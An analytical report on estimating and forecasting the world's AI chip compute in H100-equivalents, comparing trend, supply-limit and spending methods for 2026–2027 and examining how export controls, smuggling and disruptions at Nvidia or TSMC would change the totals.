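Researchers can also start from data centres, as Epoch AI does in its database of them. They estimate how much power each site can supply and work out how many chips that power would run. This method doesn't depend on the chip designers' revenue or prices, and it gets closer to the number of chips in use.

Amazon's disclosure provided a test of this approach. Epoch AI had estimated that two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, contained about 1.03 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total number of Trainium2s, it guessed what share of Anthropic's chips were at the two sites (70% to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used (60% to 90%). The result was 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's first published figure, which also drew on evidence about Trainium's share of wafers,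 was 2.5 million.

Amazon's total of 1.4 million implies that the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2s. Multiplying the midpoints of Epoch AI's two guesses gives only 58%. The count for the sites is consistent with the disclosure, so the error probably came mostly from assumptions about chips elsewhere. A world estimate would have the same problem on a larger scale, since the database covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

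A forecast based on TSMC's packaging did better in this case. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to package 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 300,000 for 2024 gives exactly 1.4 million. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the forecast was almost a year old and chips reach data centres well after packaging.

Converting power into compute also requires knowing which chips a site contains. If half of a one-gigawatt site's power goes to the chips, it can run about 357,000 B300s at 1,400 watts each, which provide 890,000 H100e. The same site filled with H100s, at 700 watts each, would provide 710,000. Mistaking one generation for the other would change the estimate by 20% to 25%, in addition to any error in the power figure. Epoch AI's 80% range for a typical site extends a factor of 1.5 above and below its estimate.

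Buyers' capital spending offers another check on the revenue method. Epoch AI calculated from this spending that Microsoft accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 11%. Its preferred estimates, based mainly on analysts' reports and Nvidia's remarks, are 21% for Microsoft and 13% for Meta. These checks test how Epoch AI divides the chips among owners, and an error in that division would not change the world total.

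Site counts are most useful for a company with a few very large data centres. Epoch AI uses them for xAI, whose purchases are hard to separate from the rest of Nvidia's sales. Revenue is the better starting point for a worldwide estimate, because it includes chips in data centres that nobody has identified.

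## Forecasting future compute

Nvidia's revenue suggests that all designers together sold about 8.5 million H100e in the quarter to October 2026. Forecasters can estimate future sales by extending the sales trend, adding up what factories will be able to make, or working out how much compute planned spending will buy. Nvidia's sales make up most of the trend, its designs largely determine how much compute a wafer provides, and its prices largely determine how much compute a budget buys. Only the second method accounts for TSMC's capacity, so the other two can predict more compute than factories could make.

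### Extending the sales trend

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, sales double every seven months. The researchers used a log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of sales:

ln(H100e sold in a quarter) = a + b × time in years

Sales then grow by a factor of e^b each year, so 3.3-fold growth means b is about 1.2. The fit assumes that sales grow by the same percentage every year, apart from random scatter around the line. The interval shows how precisely the data determine the slope if that assumption holds. It doesn't account for the chance that growth will speed up or slow down, which forecasters most need to know.

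The growth rate has varied a great deal. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's quarterly sales of compute hardly rose during 2022, then grew sixfold in the year to early 2024 and threefold in the following year. The middle estimate for the year to October 2026 is 2.2-fold growth. A single trend line through all these years averages the surge that followed the release of ChatGPT with the slower growth before and after it.

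Epoch AI finds 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024, which is below the earlier interval. It sees some evidence of further slowing, but this isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. Nvidia is large enough that such a lull could noticeably slow world growth. If Nvidia has 65% of sales and its sales stay flat for one quarter while other companies' sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, world sales rise by 9% that quarter instead of 26%.

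An older Epoch AI figure, 2.3-fold growth a year, describes the stock of compute instead of the flow, and covers only Nvidia chips from 2019 onward. It also accounts for retired chips, since the totals for older generations shrink over time. A stock responds slowly to a surge in sales. During 2023, Nvidia's quarterly sales grew almost sixfold, but its installed stock grew only 1.7-fold.

A forecaster can extend the trend from the last quarter of 2025, when sales came to 4.5 million H100e by Voronoi's figures. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 9.0 million in the third quarter of 2026 and total 33 million for the whole year. If they grew 3.3-fold a year, third-quarter sales would reach 11 million.

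The estimate of 8.5 million for the quarter to October supports the slower rate. Shifted back a month to match the calendar quarter, it is about 7.9 million, with a range of 6.3 million to 9.5 million depending on Nvidia's prices. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. This also fits the slower rate, because it leaves about a million H100e for AMD, Amazon, Huawei and other suppliers. Steady growth from 4.5 million to 7.9 million, continued for one more quarter, gives 29 million for the year. A reasonable figure for 2026 is about 31 million, between this total and the 33 million from the trend.

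### Building up from manufacturing limits

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much compute the world's factories could produce through 2027. It is the best-known forecast based on supply, and it accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The estimate doesn't depend on the scenario's more dramatic predictions, except for a small boost in 2027 from AI-designed chips.

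Dean split growth into two factors. The first is chip efficiency, the computing power per unit area of silicon. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, and Dean expected Rubin to perform 6 quadrillion. Because Rubin would also have about 2.4 times the silicon, efficiency would rise only 2.5-fold in three years, or 1.35-fold a year. That matches a historical trend Epoch AI had measured.

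The second factor is the total area of AI chips produced, which Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit. Suppliers were planning to expand both by about 1.6-fold a year. Dean thought they would beat those plans and double their capacity each year, but that more difficult manufacturing would take back a factor of 1.2. The result was growth of about 1.65-fold a year:

growth in compute sold = 1.35 (efficiency) × 1.65 (chip area) ≈ 2.25 a year

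Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and that this was 60% of the market, so the forecast starts from a world total of 2 million. Dean also used Nvidia's best chips to represent the average chip, on the grounds that Nvidia makes most of the world's compute and that Google's TPUs improve for some of the same reasons, such as better TSMC processes.

The table compares the forecast with later estimates. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly data. The stock at the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 2026 figures use the 31 million estimated above.

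| | Dean, April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2024 | 5 million H100e | 5.3 million |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 7 million |
| Sold in 2025 | 11 million | 14 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Sold in 2026 | 25 million | 31 million |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 51 million |
| Sold in 2027 | 60 million | – |
| Stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | – |

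The forecast was close for 2025, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from a larger stock than Epoch AI's data show, then expected it to grow 2.1-fold that year, but it grew almost threefold. Some of the difference in the starting stock comes from chips Epoch AI doesn't count, such as those sold before 2022.

Epoch AI also revises its estimates. Its *Changelog* records that in January 2026 it raised its estimate of the compute in TPUs by 36%, adding roughly a million H100e to the stock. Two months later, the correction to Amazon's Trainium2 removed about 0.7 million. The gap of 2 million between Dean's 18 million and the later 20 million is therefore not much larger than these revisions.

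Dean's growth rate was too low for 2025 because packaging capacity expanded faster than forecast. The year-end figures for CoWoS imply that capacity doubled, from about 310,000 wafers in 2024 to 644,000 in 2025. Dean had also expected it to double, before lowering the estimate to account for manufacturing difficulty. Compute per CoWoS wafer rose about 1.3-fold, close to the assumed 1.35. In 2026, packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold and compute per wafer about 1.2-fold, so total growth was 2.2-fold, almost exactly Dean's rate. The forecast for 2026 is too low mainly because it underestimated growth in 2025.

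Using Nvidia's chips to represent the whole market caused little error, because Nvidia's sales of compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and its rivals' combined sales grew 2.6-fold. The 60% share was also close to the 61% to 65% in Epoch AI's data. But if TPUs take as much of the market in 2027 as DIGITIMES forecasts, forecasters will have to estimate improvements in Google's chips separately.

### Whether wafers would run short

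Dean considered wafers "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production before 2028. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 capacity in 2023, and some of those lines were running at only 70% of capacity. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. After that, wafer supply would slow the growth in chip area from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold.

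The projected share for 2025 was 12% (3% doubled twice), in line with Epoch AI's estimates of 10% and 12%. But the projection mistakenly treated N5 and N3 as one pool. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their new designs to N3, and N3 capacity was short by November 2025, two years before Dean expected wafers to limit AI chips.

So far the mistake hasn't made the forecast too high, because other inputs grew faster than Dean expected and most chips sold in 2026 were still made on N5. The effect should be greater in 2027, when Rubin and the newer TPUs replace those chips. Dean's forecast for 2027 is sales of 60 million H100e, which is 2.4 times his figure for 2026 but only 1.9 times the actual figure of 31 million.

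### Converting budgets into chips

Most AI chips go to a few large companies that publish their capital spending, so a forecaster can also start from their budgets. The International Energy Agency, or IEA, reports that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. The calculation is:

world compute sold = hyperscalers' budget ÷ budget per H100e ÷ hyperscalers' share of compute

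Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' share at 71%. If they bought 71% of the 14 million H100e sold in 2025, they got 9.9 million, or one for every $40,000 they spent. That is about three times the average price of the chips alone. Their budgets also cover servers, networking, buildings, power equipment and projects unrelated to AI.

At the same $40,000 per H100e, a budget of $700 billion in 2026 buys 17.5 million H100e and implies a world total of 25 million. Epoch AI uses a long-run improvement in compute per dollar of about 30% a year, which raises the total to 32 million, close to the 31 million estimated from sales.

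The improvement is uneven from year to year. As Blackwell replaced Hopper, the average price per H100e across all designers fell from about $21,300 in the third quarter of 2024 to $13,100 a year later, so each dollar bought 1.6 times as much compute. This explains how compute sold could grow 2.7-fold in 2025 while hyperscaler budgets grew by only 70%. A forecaster who assumed the usual 30% improvement would have predicted 2.2-fold growth. In a year without a new generation from Nvidia, the same assumption would probably give too high a forecast.

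The mix of chip designers also matters, because a budget buys more compute if a larger share of it goes to TPUs and Broadcom can deliver them.

Budgets are also hard to predict beyond a year. Goldman Sachs expects global AI investment to rise from 0.9% of GDP in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. If the world economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, investment would grow by about 50% in 2027 but only 13% in 2028. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on lenders and shareholders, and the IEA warns that it will be sensitive to their sentiment.

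Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, and prefer to fund it in steps, looking at the returns from each before paying for the next. As projects get larger, each step takes longer to plan and build.

### What Nvidia's $1 trillion covers

Nvidia's sales outlook is a limited guide to future compute. In March 2026 the company said it could see at least $1 trillion of demand for Blackwell and Rubin. That figure covers 2025 through 2027, according to BTW Media, though some readers took it as a forecast for one year. It leaves out separately sold general-purpose processors, networking chips, chips based on Groq's technology, and Rubin Ultra. Nvidia didn't say how much of the total was firm orders.

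The previous figure was $500 billion for 2025 and 2026. If that part hadn't changed, the $1 trillion figure left about $500 billion for 2027. Nvidia's more recent guidance is higher, implying revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and $741 billion in fiscal 2028, or more than $1 trillion in those two years alone. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the guidance includes products that the $1 trillion figure excludes.

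If networking, software and other products make up the same shares of the $741 billion as in the estimate for the quarter to October 2026, about $535 billion is left for computing hardware. The table shows how much compute that buys at different average prices, and the world total if Nvidia accounts for 65% of it.

| Nvidia's price per H100e | Nvidia's sales | World total |
|---|---|---|
| $17,000 (a B300 in 2025) | 31 million H100e | 48 million |
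| $10,000 (middle assumption for Rubin) | 54 million | 82 million |
| $7,000 (low assumption for Rubin) | 76 million | 118 million |

The same revenue could correspond to totals that differ by a factor of almost 2.5, so the guidance is much more useful for forecasting Nvidia's income than the compute it will deliver. Assuming a lower share for Nvidia raises the calculated world total, to 103 million in the middle row if the share is 52%. That result would be misleading in a year of shortage, because most of the parts for rivals' additional chips would otherwise have gone to Nvidia.

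### Later forecasts in gigawatts

Several newer forecasts measure compute by data centres' power capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that AI data-centre capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to around 370 gigawatts by 2031. It draws on work by the AI Futures Project, whose original forecast reached 435 gigawatts by 2030. An earlier version of the Europe 2031 page gives the AI Futures Project's revised figure as 300 gigawatts, a cut of almost a third.

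Europe 2031 attributes the slower growth mainly to the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It builds on an estimate by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, and assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. They could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else, or 390 to 430 gigawatts if they spent half their time on AI chips. According to Longport, Patel expects this limit to matter most after 2028, since ASML makes fewer than 100 of the machines a year. The calculation does not directly depend on Nvidia, so the ceiling would be the same if Nvidia lost every customer to Google.

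Converting gigawatts into H100e requires an assumption about efficiency. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 had a rated power of about 0.55 kilowatts per H100e in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI suggests doubling that to cover the rest of the data centre, which gives 1.1 kilowatts. Dean assumed only 0.75 kilowatts for 2025, falling to 0.55 by 2027. The revised 300 gigawatts would run about 270 million H100e at 1.1 kilowatts each, or 545 million at 0.55 kilowatts each.

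Growth rates also depend on whether compute is measured in gigawatts or H100e. An increase from 30 to 300 gigawatts over five years is 1.6-fold a year. If the compute per watt also grows 1.2-fold a year, roughly what Dean expected from the H100 to Rubin, the stock in H100e grows 1.9-fold a year. The unit also affects each country's share. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100e, because its chips use more electricity for the same work.

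The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, while the AI Futures Project expects AI capacity to grow tenfold. The difference in units can't explain the gap. The IEA's 2030 figure for all data centres, 950 terawatt-hours, is an average of 108 gigawatts. AI data centres with a capacity of 300 gigawatts would use an average of 120 gigawatts even if they ran at only 40% of capacity. The IEA gives more weight to slow grid connections and equipment shortages, while the AI Futures Project starts from chip supply. If the IEA is right about power and the AI Futures Project is right about chips, many chips will sit unused until power is available, or customers will stop ordering them.

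A forecast from the website Metaculus already looks too low. In *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), the estimate was 64.8 million H100e, though only three people had contributed. With about 51 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, the stock would pass 64.8 million by the middle of 2027 even if sales stopped growing.

### Why total production limits the leading labs

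An AI developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the developer takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that the leading labs can't sustain this rate for long because their growth will eventually be tied to total chip production.

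By You's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share will grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. World compute now seems to be growing more slowly than the tripling You assumed. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the two labs would reach 80% in three years.

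Once a lab has nobody left to take compute from, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For its compute to keep quadrupling after that, world spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. You thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Some of the labs' recent growth in compute already leaves less for other users. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. This increased Anthropic's compute without adding to the world's total. Anthropic may pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site.

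The limit probably won't stop OpenAI by the end of 2027. The company has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for that year, up from 1.9 in 2025, and You uses 12 gigawatts as an illustration. If efficiency continues to improve by a third each year, 12 gigawatts would power about 19 million H100e, or 17% of a world stock of around 113 million. Dean expected the leading lab to have 15% to 20%. The limit becomes a problem when several labs plan to grow this much. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to provide the two labs with more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, equal to two-thirds of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026.

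The labs might raise the limit, since their revenue lets them sign the long contracts that persuade suppliers to build new factories. Those factories take years to build, however, so they would help little before 2028. Switching from Nvidia to another chip designer wouldn't avoid the limit, because the designers share suppliers. You doesn't expect progress to stop when the labs reach the limit. The stock of compute would keep growing for years even if spending were flat, chips would still improve, and researchers can develop new models with a fixed amount of compute.

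### An estimate for 2027

All three methods can start from the 31 million H100e estimated for 2026.

If the trend since 2024 continues, sales will grow 2.5-fold to 78 million in 2027. If growth slows to twofold, they will reach 62 million. The 3.3-fold rate would give 102 million, but sales in 2026 have already fallen behind that rate.

For the estimate from supply, each of the three main inputs has to allow the total:

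| Input | Supply in 2027 | H100e per unit | H100e allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 1.98 million wafers | 35 per wafer | 69 million |
| N3 wafers for AI | 1.75 million wafers | 32 to 39 per wafer | 56 to 68 million |
| HBM | 5.2 billion gigabytes | 12 per 1,000 gigabytes | 62 million |

The packaging row assumes that capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month and that compute per wafer increases by Dean's factor of 1.35 from 2026. The N3 row assumes an average of 170,000 wafers a month, of which 86% go to AI, as Chiam and colleagues project. Its lower figure is for wafers made into TPU v7s, and its higher figure is for wafers made into Rubins that each provide 6 H100e. The memory row, which is the weakest, assumes that output grows by half in both 2026 and 2027 and that compute per gigabyte also increases 1.35-fold.

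The three limits are close together, so about 62 million H100e is a reasonable supply-based estimate. N5 wafers and Huawei's chips could add a few million. Because the limits are so close, solving one shortage would help little. Even with unlimited memory, for example, N3 wafers and packaging would still limit the total.

The spending-based estimate multiplies the 2026 figure by 1.5 for budget growth and by 1.3 for improvement in compute per dollar, which gives 60 million H100e. These totals and Nvidia's guidance also imply a price. If the world gets 62 million H100e and Nvidia provides 65% of them, its $535 billion of hardware revenue works out at about $13,300 per H100e. That is only a fifth less than the B300's price in 2025. Nvidia's planned price increases and the cost of memory make this more plausible than the $7,000 in the table above.

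| Method | Sold in 2027 | Stock, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, 2.5-fold growth | 78 million H100e | 129 million |
| Supply | 62 million | 113 million |
| Spending | 60 million | 111 million |

The supply estimate deserves the most weight for 2027, because memory is sold out and buyers can't get more chips by spending more. The trend figure is possible only if factories or chip designs improve faster than the supply calculation assumes. All three totals for the stock are above Dean's 100 million. These totals count chips sold, so if chips took three months to go into use, roughly 20 million of those H100e would not yet be running at the end of the year.

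The results depend most on how much more compute the new chips provide for the same money or parts. The spending calculation gives 47 million H100e if compute per dollar stays at its 2026 level, and 78 million if it improves as much as it did from Hopper to Blackwell, when the price per H100e fell by about 40%. By comparison, varying budget growth from 1.3-fold to 1.75-fold changes the total only from 52 million to 71 million. In the packaging calculation, the same range of chip improvement raises the limit from 51 million to 85 million.

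Most of this uncertainty is about Rubin, because Nvidia will probably sell more than half of the compute in 2027. If Rubin is cheap per H100e because each wafer and each gigabyte of memory provides more compute, world supply rises. But if it is cheap because Nvidia accepts a lower margin, buyers save money and the factories make no more chips, so Rubin's price alone isn't enough to forecast supply.

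## How a disruption at Nvidia or TSMC would change the forecasts

The estimates of 62 million H100e sold in 2027 and a stock of 113 million at the end of that year assume that Nvidia's new chips work and TSMC's factories keep running. A setback at either company would affect most of the world's AI chip output at once.

### Why forecast errors move together

If many independent suppliers each provided a small part of the world's compute, one supplier's delay would often coincide with another's good year, and the forecast errors would partly cancel. When the suppliers' errors are independent and equally large in percentage terms, the typical error in the total is:

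error in world total = error for one supplier × √(sum of the squared market shares)

Suppose the typical error is 20%. With five equal suppliers, the squared shares add up to 0.2 and the error in the total is 9%. With Nvidia at 65%, Google at 22% and three others splitting the rest, the squared shares add up to 0.48 and the error is 14%. Nvidia accounts for almost nine-tenths of the 0.48, so the other designers do little to reduce the error in the total.

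That formula fails when the problem starts at TSMC, because all of TSMC's customers then fall short together. They provide about 97% of the world's compute, so a 20% shortfall spread evenly among them lowers the total by 19%, however many customers there are. Google's growth makes a forecast less sensitive to Nvidia's mistakes, but an earthquake in Taiwan would still affect it just as much.

A loss at TSMC would also be harder for others to make up than a loss at Nvidia. If an Nvidia product fails, Nvidia or its rivals can still use some of the wafers, packaging and memory for other chips. If TSMC stopped production, about 90% of leading-edge wafer capacity would be lost, and no other foundry could quickly replace it.

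### Delays and bans since 2024

In August 2024 the press reported that a design fault would delay Blackwell by about three months. Nvidia told investors that it had changed a mask, one of the stencils that TSMC uses to print circuits, because too few chips worked. Huang later said the fault was entirely Nvidia's.

Nvidia sold Hopper chips in the meantime, so the delay hardly affected its revenue, but customers got less compute for their money. Epoch AI records $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025. Ignoring networking, $11 billion would buy about 743,000 H100e in B200s but only 390,000 in Hoppers at the 2024 price. Replacing that much Blackwell with Hopper for one quarter would therefore reduce the compute sold by about 350,000 H100e, or 5% of the stock at the end of 2024.

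Blackwell's troubles continued after the launch, when customers cancelled or postponed some of their early rack orders because of overheating, as Epoch AI notes. An older chip still in production is a useful fallback. Sales of the older Hopper chips rose again in the quarter to July 2025, although Nvidia had just described the transition to Blackwell as nearly complete.

By contrast, the US ban on the H20 in April 2025 had a large effect on revenue and a small one on compute. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that spring, about 13% of its compute revenue, but the chips provided only about 3% of the compute it sold. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and for parts it had promised to buy. Across all products, its inventory provisions reached $3.6 billion in the first nine months of that fiscal year, up from $876 million a year earlier, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

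Washington later allowed H20 sales again, but the large orders never came. H20 revenue was only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift. The 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s represent only about 100,000 H100e, but they contain some 62 million gigabytes of HBM. That memory would be enough for 217,000 B300s, or 540,000 H100e, about five times the computing power of the unsold H20s.

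Nvidia then built up about 700,000 H200s, reportedly for China, by the end of 2025. They equaled 5% of the compute sold worldwide that year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales amount to about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Unlike the H20, the H200 appeals to buyers outside China, so any that remain can still add to the compute in use.

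Not every disruption at Nvidia affects output. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and within a week Kress, his interim replacement, had raised the revenue forecast for fiscal 2028. Nvidia had placed the orders supporting that forecast long before Huang resigned.

### What the export rules change

US export controls mainly determine where compute is located. In a shortage, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to a customer elsewhere, if one wants it.

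Since January 2026, US officials have reviewed applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, limits this policy in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) to chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, using whichever number format gives the highest result. An H200 qualifies with a score of about 15,800, but a B300 scores around 60,000 with 4-bit numbers, which is too high.

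Exporters must also certify that shipments to China won't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. These conditions are meant to keep exports from reducing American supply, and they have little effect on the world's total supply.

A second rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented compute. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points, or only about 760 H100s, counted across all linked data centres. Data centres that already provide that much must obtain a licence within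 90 days or risk restrictions on future supplies.

The November rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but generally exempts customers with US headquarters. An American hyperscaler can therefore keep building in Malaysia, while a local cloud company that rents to Chinese customers may lose access to new chips. This would probably shift compute towards the hyperscalers in 2027 without reducing the number of chips.

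Controls on manufacturing equipment can change total chip output. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expected Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the older kind that Chinese foundries use in place of EUV. Chinese chipmakers can't easily replace those machines, so a ban would reduce their output, and no other company would make up the loss. China's share of world sales is so small that the ban would have only a slight effect on a 2027 forecast.

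### Smuggling and the December hearing

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chinese customers have bought 400,000 H100e of Nvidia compute through official channels since 2022, according to its median estimate, so smuggling may well have been the larger source.

Smuggling doesn't change the world's stock of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it could greatly increase China's share. Chinese companies owned about 5% of the stock, or roughly a million H100e, excluding smuggled chips, and between 6.5% and 13% including them.

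Several cases support the claim that smuggling is large, though they don't establish the total. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. In another case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought billions of dollars of AI chips. McGuire, citing the *New York Times*, reports that it had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it.

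*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang, by then chief executive again, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said no company could stop smuggling alone. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but McGuire found his answers evasive. Epoch AI's range therefore remains the best available estimate, though its top is more than five times its bottom.

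### The risk from Taiwan

Most of TSMC's leading-edge factories and nearly all of its CoWoS lines are in Taiwan, where earthquakes are common. The strongest in 25 years struck in April 2024. TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours and put its loss at about NT$3 billion, or less than $100 million. An earthquake near its Tainan factories in January 2025 cost about NT$5.3 billion, but TSMC kept its revenue forecast for the quarter. These cases suggest that TSMC would lose days or weeks of output in an ordinary strong earthquake. They are weak evidence about the effects of a direct hit on the cluster in Tainan, where TSMC makes much of its N5 and N3 output.

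Electricity is a more serious weakness because a shortage would affect every factory on the island. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy. It relies heavily on liquefied natural gas for power, and its storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. A brief power cut can ruin wafers mid-process, but a blockade that stopped gas tankers could force TSMC to shut down for as long as the blockade lasted. It could also stop chemicals and spare parts from arriving and finished chips from leaving.

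A war could destroy TSMC's factories in Taiwan or drive away the engineers who run them. Rebuilding would take years, since a new TSMC factory takes years to build even in peacetime. The damage would extend beyond TSMC, because Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and several manufacturers of Nvidia's servers have their headquarters and some of their plants there.

TSMC's factories in Arizona are the main protection against such a loss. The first began volume production in late 2024 on a process in the N5 family, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, makes older kinds of chips and couldn't replace the lost production.

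When TSMC announced the Arizona site in 2020, it planned 20,000 wafers a month. At about 17.7 B300s per wafer, the rate calculated earlier, that would be enough for 353,000 chips a month, or 2.6 million H100e a quarter, which is a third of what the world bought in the third quarter of 2026. One factory could supply such a large share because AI chips use only a small part of the world's N5 wafers, but Apple and AMD would have to give up their wafers at the site.

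Packaging is the larger obstacle. TSMC has been sending AI wafers made in Arizona back to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona, and the packaging company Amkor began building one there in 2025, with production planned to start in early 2028. If Taiwan's packaging lines stopped before then, chip designers would have to rely on Amkor's plants in South Korea and on Intel, which uses a different technology. Arizona would probably produce wafers faster than Amkor and Intel could package them.

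### A delay at Nvidia and a halt at TSMC

A rough calculation shows how differently the two failures would affect the stock at the end of 2027. It starts from the supply-based estimate of 62 million H100e sold that year and assumes that sales grow at a steady rate, doubling between the beginning and end of the year.

Suppose Nvidia provides 65% of the compute, or 40 million H100e, and Rubin chips make up three-quarters of that, or 30 million. If Rubin is delayed by six months, Nvidia can ship in 2027 only the Rubin chips it had planned to ship in the twelve months to June 2027. Because shipments are growing quickly, that is about half of what it had planned for 2027, so the other 15 million H100e would arrive after 2027.

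Nvidia could make Blackwell chips instead of Rubin chips. If Rubin gets 1.35 times as much compute as Blackwell from the same parts (Dean's factor), reusing all the parts would recover 11 million of the 15 million. But Rubin uses N3 wafers and HBM4, while Blackwell uses N5 and an older type of memory, so suppliers couldn't redirect everything in time. If Nvidia can reuse half the parts, the loss is about 9 million.

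If all of TSMC's production in Taiwan stopped on 1 January 2027 and restarted undamaged on 1 July, chips packaged before January would keep arriving for about eight weeks. Almost nothing would arrive for the next six months, apart from the 3% of world compute that doesn't depend on TSMC. If TSMC kept installing equipment during the halt, output would resume at the planned level and the loss would be about 28 million H100e. If expansion stopped too, output would resume at its December 2026 level and the loss would be 35 million.

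| Event | Sold in 2027 | Stock, end of 2027 | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 62 million H100e | 113 million | – |
| Rubin six months late, all parts reused | 58 million | 109 million | −3% |
| Rubin six months late, half reused | 53 million | 104 million | −8% |
| Rubin six months late, none reused | 47 million | 98 million | −13% |
| TSMC halts for six months, expansion continues | 34 million | 85 million | −25% |
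| TSMC halts for six months, expansion stops | 27 million | 78 million | −31% |
| TSMC halts for the whole year | 9 million | 60 million | −47% |

The calculation leaves out production in Arizona, which could make the last three cases slightly less severe, and scrapped wafers and damaged machines, which would make them worse. Even after a six-month halt, the stock would grow by at least half during 2027, because 51 million H100e already exist.

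The effect of a disruption also depends on when it happens. If TSMC stopped production in mid-November, the chips due by 31 December would already have left its packaging lines, so the year-end stock would barely change. The loss would fall in the following year, and a forecaster who predicts only a year-end figure could miss the disruption entirely.

### Why a symmetric range misleads

Forecasters often give a central estimate with an equal margin on either side. A 15% margin around 113 million gives a range of 96 million to 130 million, which covers every Nvidia delay in the table but none of the halts at TSMC.

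Widening the range symmetrically doesn't solve the problem, because no plausible upside surprise is as large as the worst disruption. A symmetric range that included 60 million would extend to 166 million, which would require sales of 115 million H100e in 2027. Wafers, packaging and memory each limit sales to about 62 million.

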